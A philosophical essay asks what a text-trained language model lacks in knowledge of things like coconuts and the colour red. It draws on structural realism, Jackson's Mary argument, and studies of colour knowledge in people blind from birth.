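Most of what a text-trained model doesn't know about coconuts is relational. It may not know exactly how a coconut sounds when shaken, or how hard someone has to hit it to break the shell, but people could measure these things and write them down. People also know what a coconut consists of. Even if the model learned all of this, it still wouldn't know what coconut tastes like, which anyone who has eaten one knows. It also wouldn't know what underlies the charge and mass of the coconut's particles, if anything does, but nobody else does either.

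The look of red is the hardest case. Human colour space is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellow, for instance, is much lighter than the most vivid blue. In a perfectly symmetrical space, we could exchange red and green without changing any of the similarities among colours, but in human colour space the relations may be enough to single out red's place. Someone could know that place exactly, though, and apparently still not know how red looks. Sighted people know how it looks, while people blind from birth and text-trained models do not.

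### Ignorance that people share

Russell wrote in 1919 that whatever structure leaves out "always eludes words and baffles description". Holder (2024), in *The Structure of an Unknowable System*, quotes the passage as an early reply to followers of Immanuel Kant, who held that we cannot know things as they are in themselves. If Russell was right, no text could teach a model about the natures of things, and no physicist could describe those natures in print either.

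Several later philosophers have argued that people are ignorant of intrinsic natures, a view they call humility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rae Langton, David Lewis and Frank Jackson all hold positions close to epistemic structural realism. Jackson wrote in 1998 that "we know next to nothing about the intrinsic nature of the world".

Langton draws her argument from Kant. We can learn about a thing only through its effects on us, and these effects depend on its powers. But its powers do not follow from its intrinsic properties alone, since a thing with the same intrinsic properties could have had different powers under different laws of nature. So we learn nothing about what a thing is like in itself from knowing its powers.

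Lewis asks us to suppose that physicists have a complete and correct theory, which describes a role for each basic property. Suppose property A plays the role of charge and property B plays some other role. In a world where A and B had exchanged roles, every instrument would give the same readings and people would write the same physics books. We couldn't tell by observation which of the two worlds we live in, so we don't know which property charge is.

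The argument assumes that A could have played a different role. If a property is nothing more than what it does, "A in the role of B" makes no sense, and there is nothing for us to be ignorant of. Jackson objects that this answer leaves it a mystery what stands in these causal relations. Critics can also say that the ignorance Lewis describes is harmless, since swapping A and B would change nothing that anyone could observe or do.

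If the humility arguments succeed, a model's ignorance of what underlies charge is not a defect, since a physicist with a laboratory is equally ignorant. The Kantian version extends to everyday objects. Holder gives the example of an avocado tree outside his window. He can see the tree, but a Kantian would say he cannot know its nature. On this view, a person holding a coconut would know no more about its intrinsic nature than a model that has only read about coconuts.

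But the person does have experiences of the coconut. Peter Unger, who also thought that our knowledge of the world is purely structural, held that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are the non-structural part of reality. If he is right about qualia and people know their own, they know something that a being without experiences could not.

### Mary and the look of red

In a 1982 article, Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and television. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. It seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. He later rejected this conclusion, but philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

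Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains no information, only the abilities to recognise red things by sight, imagine red and remember seeing it. On this view, a text-trained model lacks these abilities, and a camera might provide at least the first. Earl Conee objected that Mary would know what red is like while looking at it even if she could not imagine it. He proposed that she gains acquaintance with red, which is neither an ability nor knowledge of a further fact.

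Other philosophers believe that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Someone may know that Samuel Clemens was born in 1835 without realising that Mark Twain was born that year, although they are the same man. Similarly, Mary may already have known about the brain state we call seeing red, but she could not think of it as people who have been in that state can. On this view, a model that had learned everything Mary learned from her books would have the fact but lack this way of thinking about it.

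Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He argued that if her captors tried to fool her with a blue banana, she would notice at once, because she would know exactly how blue and yellow things affect her brain. He thought we find this hard to believe because we picture someone who knows a lot rather than everything. Dennett may be right that we can't trust our intuitions about complete knowledge, but the knowledge of real models and people is far less complete than Mary's. The other replies all accept that there is something Mary can't gain in her room, but disagree about whether it is a skill, acquaintance with color, or a way of thinking.

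Some mistakes that seem to come from a lack of experience have another cause. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) uses the Mary thought experiment to introduce tests of what language models miss. In one example, models seem to have all the descriptive facts about the letter H but have trouble folding it along its horizontal axis. The answer follows from a description of the letter, since the lower halves of the two uprights land on the upper halves and leave a shape like a square-cornered U. Someone who had never seen a letter could work this out, so a model that cannot has failed to use a structure it could have learned from text.

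### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who have never seen colour are a better comparison for language models than Mary, who is fictional and has seen black and white. The empiricist philosophers John Locke and David Hume thought such people could not acquire coherent ideas of colour. Abdou and colleagues point to recent studies that suggest otherwise.

Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992) had people with normal colour vision, colour-blind people and totally blind people judge how similar pairs of colours are. Colour-blind participants' judgements were much closer to normal when they had only the colours' names than when they looked at the colours. They had evidently learned from other people how colours relate, including relations they could not see themselves. *Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling* (2024) lists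 this study among several that looked for knowledge of the visual world in blind people. Together, these studies provide substantial evidence of such knowledge, although it remains unclear exactly how blind and sighted people's concepts differ. Saysani and colleagues (2018) also found that people blind from birth have a striking grasp of which colours are similar.

Blind people know less about the colours of particular things than sighted people do. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35. The participants ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

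Kim and colleagues also found that colour was the feature sighted people could most easily put into words. If blind people learned how animals look mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, but they did not. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that bats are mammals can infer that they have fur. A text-trained model differs because it has read far more sentences about the colours of animals than anyone hears in a lifetime.

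In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to have the same colour, and expected this less strongly of two cars. They also made similar inferences about objects they had never heard of, and gave similar explanations. The blind participants had learned from language how an object's colour depends on what it is and what it is for, even when they had not learned which colour it has. In such cases they lacked a fact as easy to state as "bananas are yellow", so we should not assume that every gap in a blind person's knowledge, or a model's, concerns the quality of an experience.

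People can also know the colours of things without using that knowledge to compare them. Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2007) repeatedly gave blind and sighted people three items and asked which was the odd one out. When the items were fruits and vegetables, colour influenced the choices of sighted participants but not those of blind participants, even the ones who knew the colours well. Xiaoying Wang and colleagues (2020) found that one region in the left temporal lobe supported knowledge of object colours in both blind and sighted people, while other regions did so only in sighted people. Sighted people therefore seem to store what they know about colour in two forms, and blind people in only one of them.

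These studies show that people can learn many relations among colours without seeing any, but not that text alone would be enough. Blind people can feel that a fire is hot before someone tells them it is red, and they can ask questions. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that blind people's concepts strongly resemble those of sighted people, including concepts typically learned by sight. Nobody takes this to mean that blind people know how red looks, and they don't usually claim to.

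A text-trained model lacks three kinds of knowledge. First, like everyone, it does not know what underlies charge and mass, if anything does. Second, like people blind from birth, it does not know how red looks, but unlike them it also does not know how coconut tastes or how a fire feels. If it has no experiences at all, no human being is in the same position. Third, it does not know some relations that people know, either because they have not written them down or because it failed to learn them from what they wrote. At least part of the gap that Xu and colleagues measured between models and people in sensory and motor ratings is of this third kind.

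### If there are no further natures

Ontic structural realists would reject part of this division. They hold that nothing underlies charge and mass except more structure, so there is no hidden nature for physicists or models to miss, and a model that learned the whole structure of the world would have learned everything about it.

This is most plausible for quantum particles, because of how physicists count them. Suppose two particles of the same kind can each be in either of two energy states. If they were like coins, there would be four arrangements: both in the first state, both in the second, and two with one particle in each state, depending on which particle is where. If all four were equally likely, the chance of finding one particle in each state would be 1/2. For bosons, one type of particle, swapping the two does not produce a new arrangement, so there are only three, and if these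 are equally likely the chance is 1/3. For fermions, such as electrons in the same spin state, the only possible arrangement is one in each. There seems to be no fact about which particle is which, and so nothing about the individual particles that anyone could fail to know.

Chakravartty replies that this does not rule out objects. Physicists could regard the particles as individuals that no property distinguishes, or as objects that are not individuals, and quantum mechanics does not settle which. Ladyman argues that a realist should not believe in things whose status is so unclear. But physics doesn't tell us what makes a table one object either, and we still believe in tables. Steven French and Ladyman answer that we can see tables and point to them. Chakravartty responds that people can also point to things they hallucinate, so we need theories to decide which objects are real, whether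 or not we can point to them. Psillos argues more generally, in *The Structure, the Whole Structure, and Nothing but the Structure?*, that structures need objects. *Ontic Structural Realism*, a review of the position, concludes that the claim that structure is fundamental is difficult to defend on the basis of present physics.

Coconuts behave like the coins. If we scratch one and swap it with another, we can see that the arrangement has changed. So the argument from counting gives us no reason to think that coconuts are nothing but structure. Ladyman and Don Ross defend the claim that relata always turn out to be further structures, and that claim would cover coconuts too. French and Décio Krause developed a more cautious version of the ontic view, which allows for both individuals and non-individuals and leaves open which of them we find outside quantum physics. On that version, the ontic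 answer need not apply to coconuts.

Suppose ontic structural realism does apply to ordinary objects such as coconuts. Most ontic structural realists do not treat relations as bare lists of pairs, so a coconut's structure would include which relations hold, such as that it floats in seawater and that its shell is harder than its flesh. A text-trained model has only some of these relations, and it would still lack the rest even if there were nothing more to a coconut than its relations.

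The taste of coconut is a more serious difficulty. An ontic structural realist who says that nothing is missing must hold that the taste is also structure, made up of its similarities to other tastes and its effects on appetite, memory and mood. Blind people's knowledge of colour seems to count against this, since they can know how red compares with other colours without knowing how it looks. The ontic structural realist can reply that they know only a small part of the structure of seeing red, which also includes a great many relations among brain states. Dennett said something similar about Mary. This reply may be true, but the physics of identical particles gives us no reason to believe it, so the argument that taste is structure has to come from the philosophy of mind.
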